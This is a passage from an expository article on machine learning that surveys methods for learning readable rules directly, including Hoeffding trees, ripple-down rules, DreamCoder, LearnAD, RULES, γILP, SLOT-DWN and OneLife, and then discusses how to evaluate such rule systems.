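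3. Use the counts to calculate each feature's information gain, which for a tree is how much a test of that feature would reduce uncertainty about the answer.
4. If the best feature leads the second-best by more than a margin ε, replace the leaf with a test of the best feature.
5. Give each branch a new leaf with empty counts, and continue.

The margin comes from a statistical result called the Hoeffding bound:

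- ε = √(R² ln(1/δ) / 2n)

n is the number of examples that have reached the leaf, δ is the accepted risk of choosing the wrong feature, and R is the range of the gain, which is 1 when there are two possible answers. The margin shrinks as n grows.

Suppose the eight loan cases are equally common. "Guarantor" has a gain of 0.549 and the other two features have 0.049 each, so it leads by 0.5. With δ at 0.1%, the margin falls below 0.5 after 14 borrowers, and the tree can split. By this formula, a lead of 0.1 takes 346 borrowers to confirm (Domingos and Hulten print 380), and a lead of 0.01 takes 34,539.

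At the next split, steady income and low debt are equally informative for applicants without a guarantor, so neither would ever gain a clear lead. VFDT, the full system that Domingos and Hulten built, lets the user set a limit for ε. Once ε falls below it, VFDT stops waiting and picks whichever feature is ahead. With a limit of 0.05, this happens after 1,382 borrowers without a guarantor, and either choice leads to a correct tree.

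Each split changes predictions only for inputs that reach the leaf being split. Domingos and Hulten also prove that, given enough examples, the tree will closely match the one a conventional learner would build from unlimited data. If δ is 0.0001% and 1% of the inputs that reach any level of the tree stop there, at most 0.01% of inputs should take a different path. The proof assumes that examples arrive in random order from an unchanging source. It also treats the gain as an average over individual examples, which information gain is not, so the guarantee doesn't strictly hold for information gain.

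### Ripple-down rules

With ripple-down rules, a person writes each correction. *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (2024) explains that learning usually starts with a default rule that always applies. If a later rule gives a wrong answer because it is too general, an expert attaches an exception to it. If no rule covers the case, the expert adds an "else" clause. The system stores the case that prompted each rule as that rule's cornerstone case. The conditions of an exception must hold for the new case but not for the cornerstone case of the rule that made the mistake.

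Suppose a loan officer starts with the default "not repaid" and adds one condition at a time.

| Case that arrives | Current answer | Rule the officer adds |
|---|---|---|
| 8: steady income, low debt, guarantor | not repaid | If steady income, repaid |
| 5: steady income, high debt, no guarantor | repaid | Exception to the steady income rule: if high debt, not repaid |
| 6: steady income, high debt, guarantor | not repaid | Exception to the high debt rule: if guarantor, repaid |
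| 2: no steady income, high debt, guarantor | not repaid | Alternative to the steady income rule: else if guarantor, repaid |

The rules now give the right answer for all eight cases. The exception for case 5 applied only to people with a steady income, so the answers for everyone else stayed the same. But it also changed the answer for case 6 from right to wrong, and the officer did not find out until such an applicant arrived. The check against case 8 could not have revealed this, because it protects only the stored case.

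Pathology laboratories use ripple-down rules to add comments to patients' test results. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, describes PEIRS, which a Sydney hospital used from 1991 to 1995. A doctor training in chemical pathology wrote about 2,000 rules, all but 200 after the system entered routine use. PEIRS commented on about 100 of the laboratory's 500 daily reports, and a pathologist checked the comments.

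Pacific Knowledge Systems, a company that grew out of this work, sells a version that can reach several independent conclusions about one case. Its customers use over 800 sets of rules, the largest with about 16,000 rules. Pathologists typically take a minute or two to add a rule, because they have already noticed the feature that makes the current comment wrong. Users of one set of 3,000 rules spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each of the next seven, which averages roughly two minutes per rule.

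*Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) gives good evidence, from the company's logs, that users can correct a rule set very quickly by adding rules, however large or old the set is. The logs also show experts still adding rules after years of use, so quick corrections did not lead to a finished set.

There is less evidence about accuracy. According to the appendix, customers issue over 80% of patient-specific reports without a human check, and one large laboratory reduced errors in test requests by 73%. The appendix gives no error rate for the comments, and a laboratory's decision to stop checking them doesn't show that they are right. Many of the figures come from the company, and Paul Compton, who helped develop the method, owns a small share of it.

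The appendix also describes a study in which IBM researchers compared ripple-down rules with a commercial tool and two statistical learning methods for cleaning up Indian street addresses. All four did about equally well on addresses from the region that supplied the training data, but ripple-down rules did much better on addresses from all over India, probably because the people writing the rules knew what an address should look like. If so, the advantage came more from human knowledge than from adding rules one at a time.

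*Implementing Knowledge Representation and Reasoning with Object Oriented Design* (2026) describes an extended version of the method that saves the rules as ordinary Python code, which programmers can edit directly.

### Learning a library of functions

Library learning adds to the language in which a system writes its rules or programs. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, present a system that learns to write programs from a few examples of what each should do. It repeats three phases:

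1. Wake: search for programs that solve the training tasks, using a neural network to suggest which functions to try.
2. Abstraction: rewrite these programs in equivalent forms to expose parts that they share. Turn a shared part into a new function if this reduces the combined length of the library and the programs.
3. Dreaming: train the network on tasks already solved and on random programs built from the library.

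For example, one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts one from every number. Both apply an operation to each element, so the abstraction phase adds a function that does this for any operation. DreamCoder can then use this function in harder tasks. Rewriting the old programs with the new function doesn't change what they compute.

In the list tasks, DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, keeping only the elements that pass a test. It used filtering to find the largest number, then used that function to find the nth largest, and then sorted lists by taking the largest, the second largest and so on. The sorting program needs five function calls, while the same program written in the original language needs 32.

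Shorter programs are much easier to find because the search effort is roughly the number of available functions raised to the power of the number of calls. With 10 functions and 32 calls, there are 10³² combinations. A library of 30 functions offers more choices at each step, but a program with five calls has only about 24 million combinations.

Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder on 108 text-editing problems, such as turning names into initials, from a 2017 competition. With ten minutes per problem, it solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards. Under the competition's more generous limits, it solved 84.3%, slightly more than the best competitor's 82.4%. In another experiment, it learned 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical data. In the process, it built a general inverse-square formula and used it for both gravity and electric force. Versions without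 the abstraction phase or the neural network solved fewer new problems, so both the library and the network contributed to these results.

DreamCoder chooses functions that shorten its solutions to past tasks. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) proposes that people instead choose abstractions they expect to need later. A function that helped with past tasks may be of little use if the next tasks are different.

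*VeriBase* (2026) describes two later systems for programs: Stitch, which finds shared parts more efficiently, and LILO, which adds a language model and writes documentation for the library. *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the wake-sleep cycle to mathematical proofs. The system collects intermediate results from its proofs, groups similar ones, and prompts a language model for lemmas (small reusable theorems) that would help prove each group. It keeps only lemmas that it can prove, and removes rarely used ones when the library is full.

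With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the language model, DreamProver solved 181 of 303 problems on six benchmarks, while Hilbert, an earlier proof system using the same model, solved 136. DreamProver's library had fewer than 100 lemmas, and Hilbert was allowed to break problems down further. But the two systems differ in other ways, so these totals don't show how much of the gain came from reusing lemmas.

A system can improve without reusing what it has learned, so reuse has to be checked separately. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examined TroVE and LEGO-Prover, two earlier systems that used language models, and found that neither directly reused the tools it had learned. Their designers had relied heavily on accuracy and had not directly observed how the systems used their libraries. A follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), suggests that LEGO-Prover's lemmas were too specific to help with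 other problems, so its library could keep growing without making new problems much easier to solve.

### Correcting a network

The loan example shows why correcting one answer in a network can change others. Suppose borrowers like the one in case 2, who have a guarantor, high debt and no steady income, stop repaying. The unit from the section on extraction has weights of 2 for a steady income, 2 for low debt and 4 for a guarantor, and predicts "repaid" if the total exceeds 3. Case 2 has a total of 4, so the unit wrongly predicts "repaid".

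A simple training rule lowers the weight of each active input by 1 and raises the threshold by 1. The guarantor weight becomes 3 and the threshold becomes 4, which corrects case 2, where the applicant has a guarantor. But the same change makes the unit reject the applicant in case 7, who has a steady income, low debt and no guarantor, because the total of 4 no longer exceeds the threshold.

Training on case 7 again solves the problem. The weights for steady income and low debt rise to 3, the threshold falls back to 3, and the unit classifies all eight cases correctly. This remedy, called replay, requires developers to keep old examples or generate substitutes. Without it, training on new material can make a network lose much of what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. DreamCoder's neural network also faces this risk. Half of its training consists of replayed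 tasks, partly so that it doesn't forget how to solve them.

Researchers also try to edit single facts in language models by changing selected weights. Those weights also affect other answers, so an edit can change what the model outputs about unrelated facts. It can also fail to update answers that depend on the edited fact.

With relational rules, correcting a fact automatically updates the answers that depend on it. In the family example, suppose the records are corrected to show that Dan's mother is Gwen, not Fay. If Gwen is also recorded as female, the grandmother rule will now give Gwen as Eve's grandmother instead of Fay, and every answer about Ann's family will stay the same.

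### When one rule changes distant answers

An edit to a rule system can also affect more cases than its author intended. The decision list for the loan data begins with "if guarantor, repaid", so it also gets case 2 wrong once such borrowers stop repaying. The lender could fix this in several ways, which are compared below with the single correction to the network unit.

| Change | Cases whose answers change |
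|---|---|
| Exception to the guarantor rule: if no steady income and high debt, not repaid | 2 |
| New first rule: if debt not low, not repaid | 2 and 6 |
| New first rule: if no steady income, not repaid | 2 and 4 |
| One correction to the network unit | 2 and 7 |

Putting "if debt not low, not repaid" at the top corrects case 2 but wrongly rejects the applicant in case 6, who has a steady income and a guarantor. It also makes the list's old rule about high debt useless, because no applicant with high debt reaches it. In a list with 20 yes/no features, a new first rule with one condition would decide half of all possible inputs (524,288). The same rule at the bottom could affect only inputs that no earlier rule covers.

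Adding a rule to a rule set can only change an answer from "not repaid" to "repaid", so the lender has to narrow the guarantor rule to reject case 2. The shortest replacement that leaves the other answers unchanged uses two rules, "guarantor and steady income" and "guarantor and low debt", so the set grows from two rules to three.

Repeated corrections can make a model longer than necessary. The guarantor appears twice in the loan officer's four ripple-down rules, and one of the rules is an exception to an exception. If cases 2, 7 and 5 had arrived in that order, an officer who also added one condition at a time would have needed only three rules. An officer who chose both conditions for case 7 at once would have needed two.

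Hoeffding trees have a similar weakness, since an early test stays at the top even if later data favour another. Hulten, Spencer and Domingos (2001) dealt with this in CVFDT, which grows an alternative subtree when part of the tree becomes doubtful and switches to it once it is more accurate. *Extremely Fast Decision Tree* (2018) presents a learner that splits earlier and keeps revising its splits. It had a lower error than VFDT on most benchmarks, although VFDT was slightly better on three sets of simulated physics data. CVFDT and the 2018 learner both lose some of the benefit of incremental construction, because replacing a test near the top can change many rules at once.

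Changes can spread even further in recursive programs. Suppose someone adds the rule "X is Y's ancestor if X is Y's step-parent" to the two rules for "ancestor". The step-parent's own parents and grandparents also become the child's ancestors, although the new rule doesn't mention them. Yet the step-parent doesn't become an ancestor of the child's children, because the existing recursive rule follows only "parent" links. Changing a library function can also have wider effects. For example, a change to DreamCoder's filter function could alter the functions that find the largest number, find the nth largest and sort a list.

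## How much accuracy and range does direct rule learning give up?

Rules that people can read, reproduce and edit may still be a poor choice if they make many more mistakes than a network. The loss in accuracy is often small when each input is a row of named features, as in the loan table. It can be much larger for long sequences and images, where the learner also has to work out which features its rules should refer to.

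### Tables of named features

In the experiments by Qiao and colleagues, the Decision Rules Network was only 1 to 3 percentage points less accurate than a conventional network.

Brain scans give a harder test. Andrews, Ahmadi-Abhari and colleagues (2025), in *LearnAD*, tried to distinguish 152 people with Alzheimer's disease from 152 healthy people of similar age and sex. Standard imaging software turned each person's scans into a table of connection strengths between 84 named brain regions. The researchers discarded 70% of the connections as unreliable, which left about 1,000 per person. LearnAD then works in two steps:

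1. Train a statistical model on all the connections and keep the few that contribute most to its predictions. The researchers tried a decision tree, a random forest and a graph network, which is a neural network that passes values along the connections of a graph.
2. Give these connections to FastLAS, an ILP system that looks for the rules with the lowest total of length and penalties for errors.

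FastLAS finds the best rules for each task it receives. But to save time, the researchers divided the patients into three or four groups, learned rules for each group and combined them, so the final rule set may not be the best one overall.

| Model | Connections available | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | all | 69.9% |
| Graph network | all | 68.9% |
| Support vector machine (a boundary between the two classes) | all | 66.4% |
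| Decision tree | all | 58.6% |
| Random forest | 6, chosen by a forest | 70.7% |
| Decision tree | 3, chosen by a tree | 63.9% |
| LearnAD rules | 6, chosen by a forest | 65.7% |
| LearnAD rules | 3, chosen by a tree | 65.7% |
| LearnAD rules | 4, chosen by a graph network | 63.0% |

Guessing would be right half the time. The forest trained on all the connections is 19.9 points more accurate than guessing, and the best rules are 15.7 points more accurate, so the rules keep about four-fifths of the forest's advantage. The 4.2-point gap is about 13 of the 304 people. The best rule set is also far shorter, with about 23 atoms (the basic statements that make up a rule), compared with 251 in the full decision tree and 797 in the forest.

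Andrews and colleagues suggest that simple rules can capture most of what the graph network learned. Rules built from the connections the network selected keep about two-thirds of the network's advantage over guessing, so the result only loosely supports their claim.

LearnAD doesn't use its statistical model to make predictions, so every step from the table to the answer is readable. But the model determines which connections the rules can use, and if it is a random forest or a graph neural network, the reasons for that selection are hard to read.

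### Does a good simple model usually exist?

Rudin claims that a readable model need not be less accurate. Part of her argument is that many different models of the same data can have nearly the best possible accuracy, and that a large set of such models will often include one that people can read.

The loan data show how this can happen. There are 256 possible models, each a different way to assign "repaid" or "not repaid" to the eight cases. Only one makes no mistakes, and it takes two rules with three conditions to write as a rule set. If the lender accepts one mistake, nine models qualify, including the single condition "guarantor". With three mistakes, 93 qualify, including one with no conditions, which predicts that everyone repays.

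The argument is most convincing when chance strongly affects the outcome. Nobody can predict reoffending very accurately from a few facts about a person's age and criminal record, so a complicated model has little extra information to use. Small datasets also make models hard to tell apart. With 304 people, an accuracy of 66% has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, before allowing for other sources of variation.

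However, a large collection of good models doesn't have to include a simple one. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" when an odd number of 20 features are true. A model can get over 10,000 of the roughly one million possible inputs wrong and still be 99% accurate, so the number of good models is enormous. But if every path in a decision tree leaves at least one feature untested, the tree is right exactly half the time, because changing the untested feature reverses the correct answer. A tree would need over a million leaves to be 99% accurate.

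Few practical tasks are this awkward, but image recognition has a similar problem. The brightness of any one pixel gives almost no information about whether a picture contains a dog, so no short rule about pixels will work. Rudin makes the claim mainly for data with meaningful features.

LearnAD is a less extreme case, in which a new forest was five points more accurate than the rules when both used six connections chosen by a forest. A better rule set might exist, since FastLAS favours short rules and processed the patients in groups. An exhaustive search such as CORELS could determine whether one exists for a particular dataset, but only among rules built from the conditions its designer supplied.

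### Sequences of events

Rules about sequences must specify when events happened as well as what they were. *What Comes Next and Why* (Bauerschmidt, Valera and Vreeken, 2026) presents RULES, a system that predicts the next event in a sequence. A rule might be that a customer who bought a computer case 1 to 43 days ago and a processor 2 to 21 days ago will probably buy a motherboard or a power supply next.

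RULES learns the events, the time windows and their combinations through soft logic layers that become exact by the end of training. Each rule that applies adds a score to every possible next event, and the system predicts the event with the highest total.

The researchers compared it with PPM, which predicts from the last few events and ignores how long ago they happened, with XGBoost, which adds up the scores of many decision trees, and with a transformer. The table gives accuracy on withheld data, with the number of rules in brackets. Each sequence of recent events counts as a rule for PPM, and each distinct leaf counts as one for XGBoost.

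| Dataset | RULES | PPM | XGBoost | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holidays | 97.6% (26) | 100% (14) | 100% (1,455) | 100% |
| Bach chorales | 21.0% (33) | 31.4% (180) | 37.7% (34,462) | 39.4% |
| Commits | 19.6% (51) | 18.1% (80) | 17.0% (83,965) | 20.1% |
| Rolling mill | 34.1% (77) | 67.6% (9,583) | 68.8% (640,723) | 71.2% |
| Amazon purchases | 6.5% (42) | 15.2% (993) | 15.4% (5,149,683) | 17.6% |

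On Commits, RULES is within half a point of the transformer's accuracy and ahead of PPM and XGBoost. On the rolling mill and Amazon data, it is less than half as accurate as the transformer, mostly because the rule set is kept short. PPM and XGBoost can also be written as rules, and on the rolling mill data they come within four points of the transformer, but their rule sets, one with 9,583 rules and the other with 640,723, are too long for anyone to read.

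Accuracy also depends on the form of the rules. On Holidays, 14 rules about recent events are enough for perfect accuracy, but RULES learned 26 timed rules and still fell short of it.

Direct rule learning gives up much less when the data itself comes from rules. Bauerschmidt and colleagues generated artificial sequences from 20 hidden rules, mixed with random events. RULES came close to the transformer's accuracy and exceeded it when there was a lot of noise. Most of the rules it learned matched hidden rules well, although it missed some and often left conditions out of long ones. Given completely random sequences, it correctly returned no rules.

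RUNES freezes the learned rules and trains a transformer to adjust their scores. This brings accuracy to within 2.4 points of the ordinary transformer on all five datasets, although RUNES is less accurate than the rules alone on Commits. A user can see which rules applied and how much the transformer changed their scores, but not why it changed them.

Averaged over the other four datasets, at least one rule applied to 64% of the test predictions. In 17% of these cases the transformer corrected the rules' answer, and in 3% it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. RUNES was right in 57% of the cases where a rule applied and 55% of those where none did, so whether a rule applies is a poor guide to whether RUNES's answer is reliable. On the Amazon data, a rule applied to only 17% of predictions.

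### Images and learned predicates

A rule about an image needs predicates such as "red" or "same shape", which the pixels don't supply. The usual solution is a pipeline in which a perception network turns the image into symbols and a rule learner works with the symbols. NeSyFOLD depends on a network that has already learned from labelled images. Gao, Soldà and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks*, present γILP, which needs labels for whole images but not for the objects in them:

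1. A pre-trained image network turns each object into a list of numbers.
2. A clustering method groups objects with similar lists and adjusts the groups during training.
3. A rule network learns which groups, or pairs of groups, make an image positive. Its rules contain unnamed predicates, such as "an object from group V and an object from group R stand in relation p₁".
4. A language model that accepts images receives sample objects from these groups and suggests a name for the predicate.

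The researchers tested γILP on Kandinsky patterns, which are pictures of coloured circles, squares and triangles. Each pattern had 30 training and 30 test images. The table shows each model's best accuracy from ten runs. The vision transformer is a conventional image classifier, and the two language models date from 2025.

| Pattern | γILP | Vision transformer | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
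| At least one red object | 100% | 80% | 100% | 38% |
| At least one triangle | 100% | 90% | 100% | 78% |
| Two pairs | 75% | 63% | 46% | 67% |

γILP, which learns rules, was more accurate than the conventional classifier on all three patterns, perhaps because simple rules are easier to learn from 30 examples. But taking the best of ten runs inflates every model's accuracy, and the 12-point difference on the last pattern amounts to only about four images.

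The rule for the last pattern is also incomplete. A positive image must contain two pairs of objects with matching shapes, where one pair also matches in colour and the other doesn't. γILP's rule requires only that two objects have the same shape and different colours. The name given to the rule describes it accurately, but the rule covers some negative images as well as all the positive ones.

Longer rules are harder to learn. In another experiment, images of handwritten digits replaced the numbers in standard ILP tasks. γILP learned complete definitions of "odd", "even", "predecessor" and "less than" without knowing which digit each image showed. It did not find complete definitions for multiples of three or five. A number is a multiple of three if it comes three steps after another multiple of three, and writing this with "next number" takes four variables. The definition for multiples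 of five takes six. Both definitions were too long for γILP to learn within the time limit, whereas GPT-5 produced complete rules for every task.

### A logic network for visual puzzles

*Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Say Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci, 2026) replaces the rule learner with a network of look-up tables called SLOT-DWN. A frozen perception network separates an image into objects and describes each with 64 numbers. SLOT-DWN compares each number with five cut-off points, which gives 320 yes/no values per object. Its first logic layer compares the corresponding values of two objects, later tables combine the results, and the final score is the number of "yes" outputs.

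In one set of tasks, the researchers trained the system on five objects and tested it on 95 others. It was 98.6% accurate at judging whether two objects were the same, compared with 88.0% for OCRA, the strongest transformer-based system tested. On three more complicated tasks, the system's accuracy ranged from 2 percentage points below OCRA's to 3 points above.

SLOT-DWN was weaker on puzzles like those in IQ tests, where the system chooses the missing panel of a three-by-three grid. Its accuracy was 94.4% when one rule governed the grid and 80.3% when three did. Slot-Abstractor, another transformer-based system, scored 99.5% and 88.3%. SLOT-DWN compares only the matching values of two objects at a time, which Say Eren and colleagues suggest makes it hard to combine several rules.

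The logic stage needs about 0.7 million arithmetic operations per puzzle, while the corresponding stage of Slot-Abstractor needs 274 million. But both systems use the same perception method, which takes about 13,600 million operations, so the total saving is only about 2%.

The researchers tested whether SLOT-DWN represents the puzzles' rules by training probes, which are simple classifiers, on the values inside the network. The probes had to predict whether a puzzle's rule ran along the rows, the columns or one of the two diagonals, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. As a control, the researchers repeated the test on logic layers with random, untrained tables.

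| Values given to the probe | Familiar shapes | New shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of objects, before the logic layers | 67.5% | 64.7% |
| First logic layer, random tables | 75.9% | 70.4% |
| First logic layer, trained | 80.7% | 72.4% |
| Second logic layer, random tables and wiring | 71.4% | 65.8% |
| Second logic layer, trained | 86.4% | 80.3% |

The first layer makes the direction easier to detect, but most of that improvement appears even with random tables. By design, this layer compares matching values, so it exposes similarities between objects whatever its tables contain. Training matters much more in the second layer, where the trained version scores about 15 points higher than the random one. Other probes for which attribute the rule changed, such as size or rotation, scored 79.3% before the logic layers and 81.4% after the second, so the perception network had already made most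 of that information detectable.

A successful probe shows that information about the rule is present, but not that the network uses it to choose its answer, and it doesn't produce a readable rule. SLOT-DWN has the same problem as the logic gate networks. Each of its tables is exact, but the inputs are values such as "the twelfth number for this object exceeds the third cut-off point", which have no obvious meaning.

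In both γILP and SLOT-DWN, the perception network remains a black box, and accuracy can depend heavily on it. With an image network that didn't separate objects, SLOT-DWN's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 60.8% on one task and from 88.5% to 57.4% on another. A reader can check how γILP's rules combine their symbols, but needs separate tests to check whether the symbols have the right meaning.

### Rules written by a language model

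A language model can supply predicates and rules together by writing short programs with ordinary names. Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *One Life to Learn*, use this approach to build a world model, which predicts how an environment will change after an action. Their system, OneLife, learns from a single attempt at a survival game in which the player collects materials, makes tools and fights zombies. The researchers rebuilt an existing game, Crafter, so that programs could read its full state as text. OneLife works in four steps:

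1. A language model plays the game and tries to discover how it works. It receives no rewards. The instructions mention general features of survival games, such as enemies and tools, but not this game's rules.
2. A program compares the state before and after each action. For every change, a language model writes a law: a short piece of Python code with a condition for when it applies and an effect on part of the state.
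3. The system gives each law a weight according to how well it predicts the recorded changes.
4. To predict the next state, the system combines the weighted predictions of all the laws that apply.

One of the learned laws applies when the player acts on a stone while carrying a pickaxe. It adds one stone to the player's inventory and replaces the stone on the map with grass.

Some events are random, so a law can give probabilities. For each possible value v of an item in the state, such as a zombie's position, OneLife calculates:

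- score of v = the product, over the laws that apply, of (the law's probability for v) raised to the power of the law's weight

It then divides the scores by their total so that they add up to 1. Suppose a zombie can only move left or stay still, and the one law that applies gives an 80% chance of moving left and a 20% chance of staying still. With a weight of 1, the prediction is unchanged. With a weight of 0.5, the chance of moving left falls to 67%, and with a weight of 0 it is 50%, so the law has no influence. If zombies actually moved left two-thirds of the time in the recorded game, training would set the weight to 0.5.

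An item can change a law's weight only if the law applies and makes a prediction about that item. A zombie's movement, for example, doesn't affect the weight of a law about mining.

PoE-World, an earlier system from 2025, also multiplies the predictions of short programs. According to Khan and colleagues, each of its programs predicts the whole next state, and its designers wrote more than 30 specialised prompts for kinds of behaviour they had identified in advance. OneLife uses one general prompt, and each law predicts only a small part of the state.

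The main test covered 23 situations, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie. For each step, the model had to pick the true next state from 7 to 11 candidates, the rest of which broke the game's rules. A second measure counted the corrections needed to turn the model's own prediction into the true state, which has roughly 150 entries.

| Model | True state ranked first | Average of 1/rank | Corrections needed |
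|---|---|---|---|
| Random world model | 8.5% | 0.32 | 121.5 |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 0.26 | 27.2 |
| OneLife's laws, PoE-World's weighting method | 10.8% | 0.35 | 10.6 |
| OneLife's laws, no learned weights | 13.0% | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| OneLife | 18.7% | 0.48 | 8.8 |

The average of 1/rank is 1 if the true state always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. WorldCoder writes one deterministic program for the whole game. This probably explains its score of zero, because such a program assigns zero probability to any state that differs from its prediction in any detail.

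OneLife did better than the PoE-World method in 16 of the 23 situations. Both used the laws that OneLife had written, so the result compares only how they weight laws and doesn't show how the complete PoE-World system would perform. OneLife ranked the true state first only less than one time in five, while picking a candidate at random would succeed 9% to 14% of the time. Learning the weights made the model better at recognising the true state but slightly worse at generating it.

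The researchers also tested whether the model could choose the better of two plans in each of three situations. It chose correctly all three times, although random guessing would do so one time in eight. In two situations, it predicted the exact results, such as four swords from one plan and two from the other. In the third, making a sword before fighting zombies was twice as effective as fighting immediately, but the model predicted an advantage of only about 20%.

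Anyone who can read Python can look for mistakes in the laws. For example, the law for making a stone pickaxe checks that the player has wood and stone, but not that a crafting table is nearby, which the game requires. A programmer could add the missing condition in one line.

The finished world model doesn't use the language model, so it is symbolic and its predictions can be traced to particular laws. But nobody can inspect why the language model proposed one law and overlooked another. The language model may also have relied on descriptions of Crafter in its training data, since Crafter has been public since 2021. The test therefore doesn't establish how well OneLife would learn an environment unlike anything in that data.

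### The dispute over scale

In 2025, Thane Ruthenis, an AI safety researcher, proposed learning a readable model of the world directly. Commenters objected to the resources this would require. None of the systems above has attempted anything nearly as ambitious, but their results show where the resource requirements would rise.

OneLife uses a language model to write a law for each change it observes, in a game whose state has only about 150 entries. SLOT-DWN compares every pair of objects, so nine objects require 36 comparisons and 1,000 would require 499,500. γILP runs out of time on a rule with four variables. Better algorithms could reduce the computation these methods need, and OneLife's laws can at least be written and corrected separately.

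The result would also be hard to read. On the Amazon data, XGBoost needed over five million rules to predict purchases with 15.4% accuracy, and a model of the whole world would have to cover far more than shopping. Dividing such a model into parts could help, as it does in large computer programs, but people would still have to check that the parts were labeled correctly, as Wentworth argues.

No rule system described here matches neural networks on open-ended language. Like next-word prediction, the task RULES performs is to choose the next item in a sequence. But its 42 rules for Amazon purchases were right only 6.5% of the time, and conversation depends on a much wider range of facts and contexts than a purchase history does. The rules researchers have extracted from language models describe only small parts of those models. OneLife avoids the problem by leaving language to a neural network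 and using readable laws for the game.

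## How should a directly learned rule system be evaluated?

Fidelity doesn't apply to directly learned rules, because there is no network to compare them with. The rules are the system, so comparing them with the system would give 100% agreement even if every answer were wrong.

The last check is whether the printed rules match the running program. Developers can write a second program from the printout and run both on the same inputs, or on every possible input if there are few enough. Some disagreement is normal for a surrogate, but in a directly learned rule system a single mismatch is a bug. Suppose the program tests for an income above 29,950 and the printout rounds this to 30,000. An applicant who earns 29,980 passes the program's test but fails the printed one. A printout can also omit the default answer or the order in which the program breaks ties. With rules learned by gradient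 descent, mismatches may mean that the developers printed the rounded rules but still run the soft network, in which case the discretisation gap affects real decisions.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

The basic measure of quality is still accuracy on examples withheld from training. If it is much lower than accuracy on the training data, the rules are overfitted. But withheld examples usually come from the same source as the training data and have the same gaps, so evaluators also need examples from another period, place or group. If they know how common each kind of case is in the new setting, they can estimate accuracy there:

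- accuracy after a shift = the sum, over all kinds of case, of (that kind's share of the new data) × (accuracy on that kind)

A rule system that is right about 99% of salaried applicants and 60% of self-employed ones is 95.1% accurate if a tenth of applicants are self-employed, but 79.5% accurate if half are. A large drop when the mix of applicants changes means that the rules handle some group badly, which the original average did not show.

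### Recovering a planted rule

Nobody knows the correct rules for most real data, so accuracy alone can't show whether a learner has found them. Evaluators can instead write a rule themselves, use it to label invented examples, add some wrong labels, and check whether the learner recovers the rule. Bauerschmidt and colleagues did this with their 20 hidden rules for sequences.

Evaluators should check whether the learned rules are logically equivalent to the planted ones, because equivalent rules can be written differently. For example, "(guarantor or steady income) and (guarantor or low debt)" gives the same answer as the loan rule set in all eight cases. For yes/no features, a solver can search for an input on which the planted and learned rules differ. The rules are equivalent if the solver proves that no such input exists, and any input it finds is an example of what the learner missed.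 No algorithm can decide equivalence for all relational rules, so evaluators have to compare their answers on many test cases, such as small invented families.

Equation discovery has the same problem. Kabra, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *SurfaceBench*, tested whether programs can recover 183 equations of three-dimensional surfaces from sampled points. A sphere of radius R has several correct equations, including x² + y² + z² = R² and z = ±√(R² − x² − y²), and a third form gives x, y and z in terms of two angles. The benchmark therefore compares points on the true and recovered surfaces:

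- Chamfer distance = the average squared distance from points on one surface to the nearest point on the other, plus the same average in the opposite direction
- Hausdorff distance = the largest distance from any point on either surface to the nearest point on the other

If 99 of 100 recovered points fit perfectly and one is 10 units from the nearest true point, the recovered-to-true term adds only 1 to the Chamfer distance, but the Hausdorff distance is at least 10. An evaluation of learned rules should likewise measure both how often they differ from the planted rules and whether they ever differ.

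Before measuring these distances, the benchmark moves, rotates and rescales the surfaces to line them up, so a sphere of the wrong radius could get a perfect score. Kabra and colleagues also use a language model to judge whether two equations are equivalent, allowing for rescaled constants. A solver that compares yes/no rules doesn't need such allowances. Exact recovery was rare, at 4% for methods that use language models and 6% for the others.

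The equations are scientific formulas altered to stop language models from recalling them, for example by replacing sin(x) with sin(x² + y²). Planted rules need the same precaution when a language model helps to recover them, because a model that produces "grandparent" may be remembering the rule instead of learning it. Evaluators should also plant some rules that the learner's language expresses badly, such as "at least 10 of these 20", so that the test isn't limited to rules that suit the learner.

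### Stability

Stability is a property of the learner, so evaluators have to train it more than once. One procedure is to replace a few training examples, train again, and compare the results in two ways:

- stability of rules = 2 × (rules that appear in both sets) / (rules in the first set + rules in the second set)
- stability of predictions = inputs on which both sets give the same answer / all inputs tested

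Suppose one run finds the rules "guarantor" and "steady income and low debt", while another finds "guarantor" and "steady income, low debt and no guarantor". The stability of rules is 50% because only one of each run's two rules matches, but the stability of predictions is 100% because both sets give every applicant the same result. The data support several descriptions, so readers shouldn't treat any of them as a discovery about borrowers. Low stability of predictions is more serious for applicants, because their results then depend on which data happened to be sampled.

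### Coverage, conflicts and abstention

Accuracy doesn't distinguish between an answer that a rule supports and one that comes from the default. If the system has rules for each possible answer, evaluators can measure this separately:

- coverage = inputs to which at least one rule applies / all inputs
- conflict rate = inputs to which rules with different answers apply / all inputs
- accuracy when answering = correct answers / answers given

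A system with low coverage either relies heavily on its default or often gives no answer. In *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021) describe data on Facebook users who had liked an average of 170 of 55,814 pages. The average page was therefore liked by about 0.3% of users, so a rule that tests for one such page will rarely apply. To address this, they grouped the original features into broader ones, such as all pages about machine learning.

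A high conflict rate means many answers depend on how the system breaks ties. Accuracy on the cases a system answers is meaningful only alongside coverage, because a system could score 100% by answering one easy case and abstaining on the rest.

### Readers, edits and costs

The number of rules and conditions is easy to count, but it only approximates how hard the rules are to follow. A more direct test is to give people the rules and some new inputs, ask them to predict the system's answers, and compare their scores with those of people who haven't seen the rules. A low score means the rules are too long or their terms are unclear. A high score doesn't show that the rules are correct, or that readers would notice a mistake, as the experiments with apartment prices found.

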